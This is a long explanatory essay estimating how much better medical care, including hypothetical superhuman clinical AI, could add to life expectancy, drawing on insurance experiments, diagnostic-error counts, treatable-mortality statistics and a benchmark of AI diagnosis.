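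The RAND Health Insurance Experiment is the only one of the four in which researchers deliberately changed how much care people received. Families who received more care were on the whole no healthier, which explains the 0% at the bottom of the range. The 10% at the top seems to come from a later finding that people with high blood pressure controlled it less well when they had to pay for care, which raised their risk of death by about 10%.

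The agreement among the four methods is weaker confirmation than it seems, and Kaplan and Milstein could not explain it. The methods measure different outcomes in different groups of people, and they are not all independent, because the county data use weights that partly reflect the McGinnis estimates. Kaplan and Milstein also point out that 10% is a common result in messy data, because two variables with a modest correlation of 0.32 share about 10% of their variation. They suspect that medical care's true share is lower, because people with poor access to care also tend to have lower incomes and worse habits.

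A more important limit for forecasting is that all four methods compare people who lived at the same time, with the same medical knowledge available. They can show what happens when some people get less of the existing medicine than others, but not how many people would have lived with medicine that did not yet exist.

### Half of the recent gain came from medicine

Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020), in *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care*, studied change over time instead. US life expectancy rose by 3.3 years between 1990 and 2015. They first worked out how much each cause of death had contributed, by moving one cause at a time from its 1990 death rates to its 2015 rates. Falling deaths from ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, added 1.76 years, more than half the total. Lung cancer and stroke added about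 a third of a year each, while the rise in overdoses and accidental poisonings took away about as much. For the twelve causes that mattered most, they then divided the credit:

| Source of the change | Share of the 3.3 years | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 44% | 1.5 |
| Drugs | 35% | 1.2 |
| Other medical care | 13% | 0.4 |
| Other or unknown | −7% | −0.2 |
| Causes of death not studied in detail | 15% | 0.5 |

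"Public health" here covers any fall in a known risk that did not come from a drug or a doctor, such as from less smoking, safer cars and 1990s campaigns against putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. The negative share comes from dementia. Recorded dementia deaths rose, possibly because doctors became more willing to write it on death certificates, and Buxbaum and colleagues attributed the rise to neither medicine nor public health.

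The result depends heavily on the heart disease estimate, which comes from IMPACT, a model that researchers have applied in more than twenty countries. With models of this type, researchers calculate how many people would have died if the first year's death rates had continued, and subtract the number who actually died. They then try to explain the difference, which is the number of deaths prevented.

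For treatments, the modellers multiply four numbers for each group of patients: the number of patients, the increase in the share receiving the treatment, an untreated patient's risk of dying within a year, and the proportion by which the treatment cuts that risk in clinical trials. Suppose there are 100,000 heart attack survivors, the share taking a drug has risen from 30% to 80%, 10% would die within a year without it, and it cuts that risk by a fifth. The drug then prevents 100,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1,000 deaths. For risk factors, they multiply the change in average blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking, weight and diabetes by the effect of each on heart deaths in long-term population studies. They count any fall in blood pressure and cholesterol that did not come from pills as public health.

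Buxbaum and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the life expectancy Americans gained from fewer heart disease deaths between 1990 and 2015. They attributed 52% of the gain to drugs, 39% to public health, and 7% to other care such as surgery and rehabilitation, with 2% unexplained. Drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol mattered most. By these estimates, heart drugs added about 0.9 years to American life expectancy over the 25 years. Rising weight and diabetes offset part of the benefit of less smoking.

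The split is less certain than the percentages suggest. The model assumes that drugs work as well in ordinary patients as in trials, though ordinary patients may take their pills less reliably. It can measure a fall in average cholesterol but can't identify the cause. The evidence for other diseases was weaker. The share for HIV came from a survey of sixteen doctors. For lung cancer, new cases had fallen 25% and deaths 31%, so Buxbaum and colleagues credited public health with 81% of the improvement, the ratio of the two figures. They counted opioid deaths, including those from heroin and fentanyl, against drugs because many users had started on prescriptions. Moving those deaths to public health reverses the top two rows of the table, giving drugs 44% and public health 35%. All four researchers reported grants from the drug industry's trade association.

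Other work supports the rough size of the estimate. Frank reports that heart disease death rates have fallen by more than half in most rich countries over five decades, and that studies usually attribute about half of the fall to treatment. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* (Frakt, Jha and Glied, 2020) attributes 40 to 50% of the gains in longevity since the mid-twentieth century to health care.

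### Why 10% and 50% can both be right

The 10% figure describes differences between people at one time, while the 50% figure describes change over time. Suppose a new pill halved deaths from some disease and everyone took it from the day it went on sale. The pill would account for the entire fall in deaths but none of the differences in risk between people.

HIV is close to a real example. In 1990 the best doctors could do little about it, so better access to care would have prevented few AIDS deaths, and researchers attributed the deaths to sex and injected drugs. Effective combinations of HIV drugs arrived in 1996, and 71% of the decline in American HIV deaths between the 1994–95 peak and 2015 took place in 1996 and 1997. Frakt and colleagues point out that because treatment now allows people with HIV to live a normal lifespan, an AIDS death that would once have been attributed to behaviour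 now reflects, at least in part, a failure of the health system.

The same example explains why such shares need not add up to 100%. Many deaths have several causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented the death. Suppose 100 people die of strokes brought on by salty diets, and a pill would have saved 60 of them. Better diets would have prevented 100% of the deaths and better care 60%, which adds up to 160%. A researcher who makes the total 100% has to reduce the share for diet, care or both, and has no good reason for choosing how much to take from each. Frakt and colleagues give the case of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain only in people who have both a faulty gene and a normal diet, so the damage is 100% genetic and 100% dietary.

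These shares also don't show how much anyone can change each factor. Poor diet and lack of exercise may account for a great many deaths, but programmes to change them have had surprisingly little success.

### What removing every known risk would add

A more useful way to compare behaviour with medicine is to estimate how many years people would gain if a risk disappeared. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* (Kopec, Sayre and colleagues, 2022) does this with data from the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the causes of death in every country. The paper adjusts the Canadian death rate for each of 270 diseases to what it would be if exposure to the risk were at its ideal level, then recalculates the life table.

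| Risk set to its ideal level | Years added, men | Years added, women |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 2.45 | 1.26 |
| High blood pressure | 1.51 | 1.42 |
| High body mass index | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| High LDL ("bad") cholesterol | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Salt | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| High blood sugar | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Air pollution (fine particles) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Too little physical activity | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| All 51 factors together | 6.26 | 5.05 |

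With every factor at its ideal level, Canadian men would live to 85.9 on average and women to 88.8. The first five rows add up to more than the total for all 51 because the risks overlap. Excess weight, for example, does some of its harm by raising blood pressure, and both rows count that harm.

The gains are large for people with many risk factors. Kopec and colleagues considered a hypothetical person who smokes ten cigarettes a day, weighs too much, has high blood pressure and cholesterol, and does badly on six other factors. Correcting all ten at age 30 would add about nine and a half years of life, while correcting them at 70 would add about four.

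These estimates come from a model and have no margins of error, and the effects of diet in particular come mostly from observational studies. The model leaves out social circumstances and genes. Its ideal levels are also far from ordinary life, since they include a body mass index of 20 and a diet with one gram of sodium a day. Even so, the total gain is only five or six years, which by the Gompertz rule corresponds to cutting death rates at every age by about 40%. If everyone in a rich country lived as epidemiologists recommend, women would live roughly as long as Japanese women do today, and men a few years less.

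Health risks can also worsen and cancel some of medicine's gains. Steel, Bauer-Staeb and colleagues (2025), in *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, compared 16 European countries and the four nations of the United Kingdom. They found that the average annual gain in life expectancy fell from 0.23 years in 1990–2011 to 0.15 years in 2011–19, and in England from 0.25 to 0.07. The main reason was slower progress against heart disease and stroke. Body weight rose in every country, and Steel and colleagues concluded that better treatment of blood pressure and cholesterol had not been enough to offset this.

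### Experiments that gave people more care

When studies compare regions or risk factors, the people who received more care may also differ in other ways. A few experiments have avoided this problem by changing what people pay for care, or whether they have insurance, and then tracking their health.

In the 1970s, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 2,750 families, with 7,700 members under 65, to insurance plans. Some families had free care, and others paid part of their bills, up to a limit of $1,000 a year. After three to five years, families with the least generous plan had made about 40% fewer visits to doctors than those with free care, and their care had cost 31% less. Health was much the same on most measures, but people with free care had better eyesight and lower blood pressure. The researchers estimated that among 1,000 men aged 50 at elevated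 risk, free care would prevent about 11 deaths within five years.

In 2008, Oregon had room for only some of the poor adults who applied for Medicaid, the public insurance programme that covers more than 70 million low-income and disabled Americans (Tradeoffs, *New Studies Show How Cutting Medicaid Could Be Deadly*, 2025). The state chose among them by lottery, which gave researchers a randomised experiment with about 35,000 people. Over two years, 93% of the people with Medicaid said they got all the care they needed, compared with 69% of those without it. Fewer were depressed (25% against 33%), and more rated their health as at least good (68% against 55%), although about two-thirds of the improvement in self-rated health appeared before they had had time to use the insurance. Blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar did not change measurably.

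**Tax letters, 2017.** Neither experiment was big enough to detect a modest effect on deaths. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin (2021), in *Health Insurance and Mortality*, studied one that was. The US tax authority planned to write to about 4.5 million households that had paid a penalty for lacking health insurance, urging them to buy some. It had enough money for only 3.9 million letters, so it chose the recipients at random. People who got a letter were slightly more likely to buy insurance. Among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, the death rate over the next two years was 0.06 percentage points lower for those sent a letter than for those who weren't, or one fewer death for every 1,648 letters. Goldin and colleagues found no effect on deaths among children or younger adults.

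The effect per person insured is too large to believe. Goldin and colleagues' preferred estimate implies that each month of insurance cut a middle-aged person's risk of dying by about 10%, so two full years would cut it to about a thirteenth. Even the low end of their range implies a 41% reduction. The letters are reasonable evidence that insurance saves some lives, but poor evidence of how many.

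**Medicaid expansion, 2010–2022.** The best estimate of how much Medicaid coverage reduces deaths comes from states' decisions to open the programme to more adults, mostly in 2014. An earlier study of low-income adults approaching 65, summarised by UC Davis, found that annual mortality fell by 0.132 percentage points more in states that expanded Medicaid. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) describes a much bigger study, in which the economists Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer linked tax, census and Medicaid records for 37.5 million low-income adults aged 19 to 59. Expansion raised enrolment by 12 percentage points and lowered the group's death rate by 2.5%. If all of the benefit went to the people who enrolled because of the expansion, their risk of dying fell by about 21% (2.5 divided by 12). Wyse and Meyer estimate that the expansions saved about 27,400 lives,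 at a public cost of $5.4 million each.

States chose whether to expand Medicaid, so this was not a randomised experiment, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected deaths. But it is by far the largest study, and a 21% reduction is much more plausible than the figure from the letters. If the reduction lasted for life, it would add about 2.6 years to the life of a person who would otherwise have no insurance, according to the Gompertz rule. People who already have insurance would gain nothing. Wyse and Meyer calculate that enrolling everyone in Medicaid would close only 5 to 20% of the gap in death rates between the richest and poorest fifths of Americans.

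The difference between the RAND and Medicaid results suggests that medical care does most for people who have very little of it. The RAND families were a cross-section of Americans, and even those on the least generous plan had insurance against large bills. Wyse and Meyer studied poor people, many of whom had no insurance.

### Hanson and Alexander on whether extra medicine works

The economist Robin Hanson draws a harsher conclusion. The 2007 essay *Cut Medicine in Half* argues that people in rich countries consume so much medicine that the last part of it does nothing for their health on average. Hanson argues that regions that spend more on medicine do not have healthier people, and that the thousands of published trials showing particular treatments work are untrustworthy because researchers and journals favour positive results. Hanson therefore puts the most weight on large experiments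 that randomly give some people more medicine of every kind, and argues that these find no clear gain in health. In a passage quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hanson goes beyond the cut of about 30% in the RAND experiment and proposes a cut of 50%, because the United States spends so much more than other countries without obviously better health. The savings would be worth as much as an 8% pay rise.

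In *Half Right* (Cato Unbound, 2007), the health economist Dana Goldman agreed that people overstate the role of medicine, and credited nutrition, sanitation and less smoking with much of the last century's fall in death rates. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected more strongly in *Contra Hanson On Medical Effectiveness* (2024), starting with people who are already ill, because sanitation and wealth can do little for them. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 20% in 1995 to 12.4% in 2015, even though the 2015 patients were 2.7 years older on average. Five-year survival with heart failure has risen from 29% to 60% since 1970. Cancer survival has also risen, partly because earlier diagnosis means survival is counted from an earlier date.

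Alexander's main objection concerns statistical power, a study's ability to detect a real effect. Free insurance improves health only if it leads to more doctor visits, the visits lead to more diagnoses, the diagnoses lead to more treatment, and the treatment works. The effect shrinks at every step. In Oregon, Medicaid raised the share of people taking diabetes drugs from about 12.5% to 17.5%. The drugs lower HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by about one percentage point. If HbA1c falls by one point in 5% of people, the average for the whole group falls by 0.05 points. The Oregon researchers could not have distinguished a 0.1-point change from zero, so they would have detected no effect even if the drugs worked as well as trials say.

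In a blog post from the same year, *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness*, Hanson answered that his claim had only ever been about marginal medicine, meaning the care people get when they spend, say, $7,000 a year instead of $5,000. Vaccines, emergency medicine and newborn care clearly work. The two also disagreed about an experiment in the Indian state of Karnataka that Hanson had long cited alongside RAND and Oregon. Researchers offered free or cheap hospital insurance to about half of 52,300 people. Use of insurance rose, but health did not measurably improve over three and a half years. Alexander replied that the insurance had not made people more likely to have surgery or give birth in a hospital, so the experiment could hardly test whether hospitals help.

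Hanson's best criticism was of the tax letter study. Goldin and colleagues reported their result for ages 45 to 64, where a gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. For five other age ranges, that probability ranged from 4% to 32%.

In *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, the psychiatrist Alexander compared insurance experiments to testing whether guns kill by handing out gun vouchers and counting murders. If only three extra people fire a gun, the murder rate will barely move, however deadly guns are. Alexander also asked which half of medicine should go, if half should. In *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*, Hanson advised being wary of treatments that have weak ratings in systematic reviews, that low-spending regions or small hospitals do without, that a doctor recommends only mildly, or that patients would not buy with their own money. Alexander found this reasonable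 and close to his own view, since he too thinks a lot of medicine is useless. They still disagreed about the insurance experiments.

Alexander is right that these experiments provide little evidence about whether particular drugs work, and Hanson is probably right that much of the extra care in rich countries does little to extend life. The 2025 Medicaid study strengthens the case that insurance saves lives among the poor, though Hanson distrusts non-randomised studies.

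Hanson infers from the experiments that extra spending buys helpful and harmful medicine "in roughly equal amounts". If so, a net effect of zero could consist of real benefits offset by real harms, including deaths from medical error. A clinician, human or AI, who could tell the two apart would keep the benefits and avoid the harms. The experiments only tested more care chosen by ordinary doctors and patients, so they don't prove that better-chosen care would add nothing.

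### What a better doctor could add

Superhuman clinical AI would work with today's treatments, so the 10% is a rough guide to what it could achieve. Preventing every American death before 65 would add 5.7 years to life expectancy, so preventing a tenth of them would add about half a year. If better care cut death rates by 10% at every age, life expectancy would rise by 1.2 years under the Gompertz rule. A 17% cut, the top of Kaplan and Milstein's range, would add 2.1 years.

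The true ceiling could be somewhat higher, because existing drugs can prevent many deaths that researchers attribute to behaviour. High blood pressure and high cholesterol together reduce Canadians' life expectancy by about two years, and doctors have had cheap pills for both for decades. Weight-loss drugs can now do part of what only diet and exercise could do before. But even correcting all 51 risk factors that Kopec and colleagues studied, including smoking and air pollution, would add only five or six years to life expectancy.

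These estimates don't limit what new medicine could do. A 1990 estimate of how many deaths better care could prevent would have included almost no AIDS deaths, but by 1996 drugs were preventing most of them.

Drugs and other medical care added about 1.6 years to American life expectancy between 1990 and 2015, or 1.9 years excluding opioid deaths. A hundred years at that rate would add six to eight years. If AI compressed a century of such progress into a decade, as Amodei expects, and the new medicine were no more effective than the old, American life expectancy would reach about 86.

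## Deaths caused by missed diagnoses and poor care

Counting the people who die after a doctor misses a diagnosis or treats them badly gives a more direct estimate of what superhuman clinical AI could add than medicine's share of early deaths does. The estimate assumes that AI would get every one of those decisions right. The best-known American count is about 371,000 deaths a year from missed diagnoses. Preventing them all would add at most about a year and a half to US life expectancy, and probably much less, because many of these patients were already very ill. In the poorest countries, good care would add several times as much.

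### Counting missed diagnoses in the United States

*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates how many Americans die or become permanently disabled each year because a doctor missed a dangerous disease or recognised it too late. No register records deaths from diagnostic error, so the paper builds its estimate up from individual diseases. Permanent disability means harm at least as bad as losing an eye, a limb or a kidney. The estimate excludes harm from treating people for diseases they don't have.

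For each of 15 diseases, they multiplied three numbers:

serious harms = new cases a year × share of cases missed × share of missed cases that end in death or permanent disability

About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year, and doctors at first miss 17.5% of these strokes, or about 166,000. More than half of the missed cases, about 94,000, end in death or disability attributed to the error.

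The case numbers came from hospital discharge records and cancer registries, and the error rates from 47 clinical studies of about 943,000 patients. Evidence on harm was much scarcer. Across five studies, 374 of 1,216 diagnostic errors (30.8%) led to death or permanent disability. The team adjusted this percentage for each disease according to the severity of injuries in malpractice claims, so a missed tear in the aorta is assumed to cause serious harm more often than a missed pneumonia.

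| Disease | New cases a year | Missed or delayed | Serious harms from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 94,000 |
| Sepsis | 1,345,000 | 9.9% | 79,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 68,000 |
| Blood clots in the veins | 320,000 | 20.4% | 35,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 32,000 |
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 10,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 5,000 |

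Vascular events, infections and cancers together came to 603,000 serious harms from diagnostic error. Earlier clinical studies had found that these three groups account for 75.8% of all such harms, so the team divided by 0.758 and got 795,000 for all diseases. About 46.7% of these harms are deaths, or 371,000. Simulations that varied all the inputs gave a range of 598,000 to 1,023,000 serious harms, corresponding to 279,000 to 478,000 deaths.

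### Objections, and what records and autopsies show

The 30.8% is the weakest input, because it affects every disease. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023), an editorial in the same journal, reviews the five studies behind it. Two were surveys that asked doctors to recall an error, and doctors probably remember the disastrous ones best. Two others examined medical records that researchers had selected for warning signs of harm. The fifth used voluntary incident reports, which probably miss many serious cases. Without a control group, reviewers had to guess how each patient would have fared with the right diagnosis. The editorial therefore recommends saying that errors contributed to these deaths, since the patients might have died anyway.

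The editorial also questions the case numbers. Newman-Toker and colleagues counted a disease if it was either the main or the second diagnosis for a hospital stay, but a missed disease that kills a patient will usually be listed as the main diagnosis. Counting only main diagnoses lowers the estimate to 549,000 serious harms and 256,000 deaths, which is closer to the truth, according to the editorial.

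Earlier estimates were also disputed. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine attributed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital deaths a year to medical errors of all kinds, and a later paper raised the figure to 251,000. Shojania and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Estimating deaths due to medical error*, objected that the later paper had simply combined error rates from earlier studies. They found it very hard to believe that medical error causes one in ten American deaths, and suggested a figure nearer 25,200, according to Physician's Weekly. Newman-Toker's main estimate is higher, at one death in seven from diagnostic errors alone, but it covers clinics and emergency departments as well as hospital wards.

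Emergency doctors criticized a related review, also led by Newman-Toker, that attributed 250,000 deaths a year to errors in emergency departments. ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023) says the review's error rate came from three small studies with 1,758 patients in total. According to Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the reviewers replied that two other studies had found a similar death rate. The dispute matters here because the 371,000 figure uses the review's error rates for five diseases, including stroke and sepsis.

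**Record reviews.** Doctors can also review a sample of hospital records for mistakes. In a pooled analysis of 22 such studies, diagnostic errors harmed 0.7% of hospital patients, and in a Dutch study 29% of the patients harmed in this way died. Applying these rates to the 35.4 million American hospital stays in 2014 gives about 72,000 deaths (range 51,000 to 113,000), according to the supplement to Newman-Toker and colleagues' paper. This is much lower than 371,000, partly because it leaves out errors made in clinics and emergency departments.

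Newer reviews have found more harm. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) discusses one in which doctors reread 675 records from general medical wards at a Boston hospital. They estimated that diagnostic errors had severely harmed 1.1% of patients. If that rate held for all American hospital stays, it would mean 376,000 deaths and disabilities a year, 2.8 times the earlier figure for hospitals. Newman-Toker concedes that patients on these wards may be unusually hard to diagnose. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewers found major harm in 5 of 347 patients, or 1.4%.

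Reviews of this kind depend on judgement. In the Boston study, two reviewers reading the same record agreed only moderately often before a panel settled their differences. Reviewers also miss errors that nobody wrote down. At two emergency departments, deaths from misdiagnosis appeared 27 times as common when researchers followed up with patients, partly by telephone, as when they searched the records afterwards.

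**Autopsies.** An autopsy can reveal an error that no doctor noticed. A meta-analysis of 53 autopsy studies projected that if a modern American hospital autopsied every patient who died there, it would find a major diagnostic error in 8.4% of them (range 5.2 to 13.1%). According to the supplement, the error directly caused half of these deaths. In the other half, the right diagnosis would have changed the treatment and might have changed the outcome.

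Autopsies mostly miss errors made before the patient reached hospital. Suppose a clinic diagnoses a woman's sudden headache as migraine and sends her home. A week later she arrives at hospital in a coma, and doctors there immediately find a burst aneurysm, but she dies. An autopsy would confirm the hospital's diagnosis, even though the clinic's mistake probably killed her. Also, about 63% of American deaths happen outside hospital, where the rate of misdiagnosis may be higher or lower.

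### From deaths to years

The Gompertz rule converts each of these estimates into a gain in life expectancy, on the assumption that AI prevents all of the deaths.

| Estimate | Deaths a year | Share of US deaths | Years added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newman-Toker and colleagues, as a share of 2014 deaths | 371,000 | 14.1% | 1.7 |
| The same number, as a share of 2025 deaths | 371,000 | 12.0% | 1.4 |
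| Main diagnoses only, 2014 | 256,000 | 9.8% | 1.1 |
| Autopsy error rate, applied to all deaths | – | 8.4% | 1.0 |
| Autopsy errors that directly caused death, applied to all deaths | – | 4.2% | 0.5 |
| Hospital record reviews (hospital errors only), 2014 | 72,000 | 2.7% | 0.3 |

The first two rows differ because annual US deaths have risen from 2.63 million to 3.09 million. The estimate of 371,000 deaths is for 2014, so 1.7 years is the consistent figure, and 1.4 is right only if deaths from misdiagnosis have not grown since. Newman-Toker's 2025 update scales the total to 909,000 serious harms. At the same ratio, about 425,000 of those would be deaths, or 12.9% of the 3.3 million US deaths in 2022, and preventing them would add 1.5 years. Eliminating deaths from misdiagnosis would therefore add at most roughly a year and a half if his numbers are right, or about a year if his critics' preferred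 version is. He thinks the true share of deaths is very likely between 5 and 20%, which corresponds to 0.6 to 2.5 years.

### Why the real gain would be smaller

Like a cause-deleted life table, the rule assumes that the people saved go on to live as long as others their age. If preventing 12% of deaths adds 1.4 years to life expectancy, each person saved must gain almost 12 years on average. That is plausible for an otherwise healthy 60-year-old with a missed blood clot. But if doctors overlook pneumonia in an 85-year-old with advanced heart failure, the right diagnosis might add only months. If the patients gained an average of three years, life expectancy would rise by 0.12 × 3 years, or about four months. Nobody has measured the real average. Newman-Toker and colleagues call it uncertain but note that some young patients lose half a century of life.

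The right diagnosis also doesn't guarantee survival. Prompt recognition roughly halves the risk of death from a ruptured abdominal aneurysm, but many patients still die. In other cases, no clinician could have made the diagnosis in time because the early symptoms were too vague or the patient waited too long to seek help.

Doctors have got the rate of missed heart attacks down to about 1.5%, after decades of work on better tests, standard procedures for chest pain, and financial incentives for hospitals. Some of that improvement came from new tests, which better reasoning alone could not have provided. Newman-Toker and colleagues calculate that halving diagnostic errors for all 15 diseases would prevent about 200,000 serious harms a year. About 93,000 of these would be deaths, and preventing them would add 0.4 years to life expectancy by the same rule.

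An AI could also reduce missed diagnoses simply by ordering a scan for every headache, but this would cause more false alarms and unnecessary treatment. The American estimates don't account for those harms. They also leave out deaths in which the doctor made the right diagnosis but chose the wrong treatment, which superhuman clinical AI should prevent too.

### Treatable mortality in Europe

European statistics cover both missed diagnoses and poor care through treatable mortality, the number of people who die before 75 of causes that timely and effective health care can usually keep from being fatal. The idea dates from the 1970s, when Rutstein and colleagues listed conditions from which death was "unnecessary and untimely", according to *Healthcare Access and Quality Index*. Later researchers revised the list as medicine improved.

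According to *Regional and sex inequalities of avoidable mortality in Italy*, a cause of death is treatable if deaths from it can be avoided mainly through screening, diagnosis and treatment, and preventable if they can be avoided mainly by keeping people from getting ill or injured. Breast cancer counts as treatable, and lung cancer as preventable because most cases come from smoking. When neither prevention nor treatment clearly dominates, as with ischaemic heart disease, statisticians assign half of the deaths to each group.

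In 2023, 376,434 people in the European Union died before age 75 of treatable causes, and another 655,321 died of preventable ones (Eurostat, 2026). The leading treatable causes were ischaemic heart disease (72,845 deaths, counting only the share classed as treatable), colorectal cancer (56,993) and breast cancer (39,989). The total for treatable causes is close to Newman-Toker's, but it measures something different in a larger population.

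The EU's age-adjusted rate was 86.8 treatable deaths per 100,000 people under 75. If that rate applied every year from birth, about 6.5% of people would die of a treatable cause before age 75. A European saved from death at 65 can expect to live about 20 more years, so preventing all of these deaths would add roughly 1.3 years to life expectancy, close to the ceiling for the US.

Even perfect care could not prevent every treatable death. If a woman gets the best possible treatment for breast cancer and still dies of it at 70, her death counts as treatable, because statisticians classify the cause and don't examine her care. Comparing countries gives a more realistic target. The rate of treatable deaths was 51.7 in Luxembourg and 199.7 in Romania. If the whole EU matched Luxembourg, the same calculation gives a gain of about half a year, and 2.2 years for Romania alone. Some of the gap probably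 comes from smoking, diet and other risks that make people ill, so better care alone would not close all of it. On the other hand, these figures exclude deaths after 75, some of which doctors could also postpone.

### Poor-quality care in poorer countries

Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, estimated how many people in 137 low- and middle-income countries die because they lack good care. For 61 conditions, they compared the share of patients who die in each country with the share in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. They excluded cases that public health measures could have prevented, then divided the remaining excess deaths between people who had used health services and people who had not.

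Suppose a country has 10,000 heart attacks a year but would have only 8,000 if its people were as healthy as those in the rich countries. If 30% of patients die, compared with 10% in the rich countries, good care would save 20% of the 8,000, or 1,600 people. Suppose also that a quarter of patients never reach a doctor, and 40% of those die. Good care for only the other three-quarters would cut deaths among the 8,000 from 2,400 to 1,400. The study would attribute those 1,000 preventable deaths to poor-quality care and the remaining 600 to lack of care.

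Good care could have prevented 8.6 million deaths across the 137 countries in 2016. Of these, 5.0 million were among people who received poor care and 3.6 million were among people who did not use care. Heart disease and stroke caused a third of these preventable deaths, and 84% of those deaths were among people who had seen a doctor or nurse. For cancer the proportion was only 11%, because few patients received any care.

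A programme in India paid women to give birth in health facilities. More than 50 million did so, but survival among mothers and newborns did not improve. Many of the facilities lacked staff with the skills to handle complications.

Kruk and colleagues' estimate of deaths from poor-quality care fell to 3.2 million when they used China, Cuba, Costa Rica and Chile as the benchmark. Their data on who uses care were patchy and partly from 2002–03. A more recent paper, *Healthcare Access vs. Quality Healthcare*, gives a figure of 6 million for 2024, but this is a projection compiled from other publications and deserves little weight. The World Health Organization's figure of 2.6 million deaths a year, quoted in *Poor quality care in healthcare settings*, is narrower because it covers only patients harmed by unsafe care.

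Poor-quality care killed 82 of every 100,000 people. The world's overall death rate in 2019 was 750 per 100,000 (Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2025, *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health*), so poor care would account for about 11% of deaths. Diagnostic errors may account for a similar share of deaths in the United States, but the people who die from poor care are much younger than those who die from diagnostic errors. Kruk and colleagues calculate that each person who died from poor care lost about 44 years of life, measured against an ideal lifespan.

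### What good care could add in a poor country

*Priority Health Conditions and Global Life Expectancy Disparities* (Karlsson, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows which diseases account for the life expectancy gap between each region and a benchmark of Western Europe and Canada, where life expectancy was 82 years in 2019.

| Years below the benchmark, by cause | Sub-Saharan Africa | India | China | United States |
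|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight infectious, maternal and newborn conditions | 11.40 | 4.05 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Seven chronic diseases and injuries | 4.96 | 6.35 | 5.48 | 1.62 |
| All other causes | 5.25 | 1.14 | −1.38 | 1.64 |
| Total gap | 21.61 | 11.54 | 4.32 | 3.31 |

In sub-Saharan Africa, the largest contributions came from pneumonia and similar lung infections (2.18 years), tuberculosis (2.11), HIV (1.67) and newborn conditions (1.60). In India, heart disease and strokes from blocked arteries contributed the most, at 2.47 years.

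Combining the two studies gives a rough upper limit on the gain for a country with sub-Saharan Africa's average death rates, where life expectancy was about 60. According to Kruk and colleagues' regional figures, poor-quality care caused 21% of the region's avoidable deaths, and lack of care caused another 23%. If each avoidable death contributed equally to the gap of 21.6 years, good care would add about 4.5 years if it reached everyone who already uses health services, and about 9.5 if it reached the whole population. The assumption is crude, because an infant's death costs far more years of life than a 70-year-old's, but the gain is clearly several times the American one.

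Better decisions would add only part of the 4.5 years. Kruk and colleagues held the health system responsible for everything after a patient first seeks help, so their count includes people who died because a clinic had no drugs or surgeon, or because they dropped out of treatment. An AI on a nurse's phone could recognise tuberculosis in a patient whom the clinic would otherwise send home with cough syrup, but the patient would still need six months of antibiotics.

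## What trials of medical AI show about patients' health

Every estimate of what better medical decisions could add to life expectancy assumes that a more accurate diagnosis makes the patient healthier. Researchers have tested the accuracy of AI far more often than its effect on health. Since about 2024, AI systems have diagnosed patients from written case records more accurately than doctors. Only one large randomised trial of medical AI appears to have reported fewer deaths as its main result. It tested a program that predicts a patient's risk of death from heart tracings and can't make general diagnoses.

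### How accurately AI diagnoses

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the hardest tests of diagnosis, which Microsoft researchers built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI system reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 52-year-old man in Argentina with a fever and failing lungs, then asks questions or orders tests. A second AI has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If someone orders a test that the real patient never had, this AI invents a plausible result, because a missing one would reveal that the test doesn't lead to the diagnosis. Each test costs what an American health system charges for it, and each visit costs $300.

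The researchers' own system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) act as a panel of five doctors. The doctors rank the likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for mistakes.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| American and British doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
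| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limiting cost | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 20% understates what doctors can do. The doctors in the test worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). They were also generalists, and some cases would normally go to specialists, such as a newborn whose low blood sugar came from a tumour. Because the journal picked the cases for their difficulty, the test can't show how often an AI would investigate patients with ordinary complaints for rare diseases.

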